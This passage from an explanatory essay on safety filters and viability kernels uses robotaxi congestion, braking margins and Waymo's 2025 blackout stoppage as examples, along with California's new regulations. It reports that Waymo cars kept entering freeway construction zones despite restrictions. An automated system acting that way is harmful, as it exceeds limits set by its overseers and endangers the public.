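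These filters depend on what the model predicts in situations it has never encountered. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the training data never showed the robot entering a forbidden region. When the model simulated the robot going in, it predicted that the robot would jump straight back to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the robot enter. The paper's method accounts for the model's uncertainty, as the penalties in offline planning do, so it also depends on that uncertainty being high where the model's predictions are wrong.

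Tests are therefore the main evidence for a learned filter, but they support only modest claims. If a filter prevents failure in every one of 300 independent trials, its failure rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

### Room for error

The barrier condition gives some protection against errors in the model. If noise pushes the system out of the set, h is negative and the condition requires h to rise, so the controller brings the system back. But this works only if the controller has enough control authority left to raise h. At 10 m/s and 8 m from the obstacle, the car has h = −2. Full braking only keeps h at −2, so the car hits the obstacle.

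Engineers can create a reserve by calculating h as if the brakes could slow the car at only 4 m/s², which gives h = d − v²/8. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 11.5 m from the obstacle, then has h = −1 and is outside the set, but its real brakes can still stop it within 10 m.

The congestion example leaves no margin for model error. If 0.91 of the congestion carries over to the next step instead of 0.9, a constant w of 0.1 leads to a congestion of 1.11 even without any robotaxis, so the kernel is empty. If w were at most 0.08, the company could still hold the limit with a carryover fraction as high as 0.92. Engineers should therefore check how wrong their model can be before the kernel becomes empty.

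They must also allow for measurement error. If sensors can understate congestion by up to 0.05, a reading of 0.8 could mean 0.85, and the highest permitted u falls from 0.9 to about 0.68. This correction requires a limit on the error, and during an attack there is one only if enough sensors remain trustworthy.

### When a whole fleet stops

The congestion example assumes that the company can always choose u = 0, but cars that stop in the road remain on it. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to a state regulator, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for an answer.

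This caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections, which added to the congestion, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. In all, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all at dark signals, and in over 96% of these stops the car then drove on by itself.

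Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early on out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waiting for an answer is cautious for one car but can endanger people elsewhere. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's emergency line 31 times, and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

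In the congestion example, suppose a fleet stopped in traffic has the same effect as u = 0.5. If the cars can only stop where they are, a w of 0.1 leads to a congestion of 2, and the viability kernel is empty. It would not be empty if the cars could leave the road.

The queue for remote help should also be part of the state. Suppose a company has 800 cars and its staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If each moving car requests help once an hour, the staff receive about 13 requests a minute and keep up. If a power cut makes each moving car request help every 30 minutes, they receive almost 27. The queue then grows until 200 cars are waiting, when the 600 still moving send only as many requests as the staff can answer. Each car that requests help now waits ten minutes for an answer. If the company had sent 200 cars to the depot beforehand, it could have kept the same 600 moving without blocking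 any intersections.

Real queues can be worse, because a waiting car may hold up others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, and that poor handling of requests can make delays compound. He suggests the gridlock may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo, because its representatives declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car.

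Waymo now has alerts for sudden surges in requests and can mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars there need fewer confirmations. These changes address dark traffic lights, but fleets have since stopped for other reasons. At least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan in March 2026 after what police called a "system failure" (GDN Online). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours. A model would need to include battery charge to predict this. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

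Regulators can limit u from outside. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the department may now restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed and operation in bad weather. Emergency officials can also close an area to automated vehicles, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The announcement mentions licensing and training for remote staff, but no minimum number of staff per car.

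Companies must also report when one of their cars gets stuck in a traffic lane, and whether several got stuck at once. But according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the requirement covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. Under that definition, Waymo would have had to report at most 63 of its 1,593 stops.

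### Limits on how people respond

The main objection to this approach is that nobody has a trusted equation for how people and markets respond. The 0.9 and 0.2 in the congestion example are invented, and a city that estimated the real values could find that they change.

A controlled invariant set does not require an exact prediction, however. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara let dengue infection rates, which depend partly on social customs, take any value within estimated ranges each day. Wider ranges can only shrink the set of safe starting states, and they found that this set was highly sensitive to the rates. The result therefore depends on the estimated ranges, which came from past health reports. The model also leaves out the possibility that fumigation makes mosquitoes resistant to insecticide.

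Past data are especially unreliable for predicting responses to an action the system has rarely taken. Suppose w is never above 0.05 when the whole robotaxi fleet is on the road. Engineers double this to be safe and assume that w never exceeds 0.1. But when the company withdraws its fleet, its former passengers drive their own cars, which raises w by up to 0.1, to as much as 0.15. At e = 1, withdrawing the fleet could lead to 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05. Withdrawal still causes less congestion than running the fleet, but it no longer keeps congestion within the limit.

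Sometimes logic or physics sets a limit that no response can exceed, like the 12 m minimum in the earlier model of pedestrians' expectations. Institutions can also impose limits, such as a cap on how many decisions a person makes with an AI advisor or a charge that keeps private cars off busy roads. Engineers then have to show that the limit works, which is often but not always easier than predicting behavior. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that Waymo cars kept entering freeway construction zones despite restrictions imposed after similar incidents in May. In November the DMV banned them from freeways altogether.

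If no firm limit exists, engineers can use a probabilistic guarantee instead. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) defines the set of states from which some strategy keeps the system within its limits with at least a chosen probability. This helps more with weather or ordinary variation in traffic than with adversaries or people who respond to the system.

The robotaxi company could test its assumption by withdrawing the fleet on a few randomly chosen days and measuring w. This would show how many passengers drive instead when they expect the robotaxis back the next day, but not how many would buy a car if withdrawals became common.
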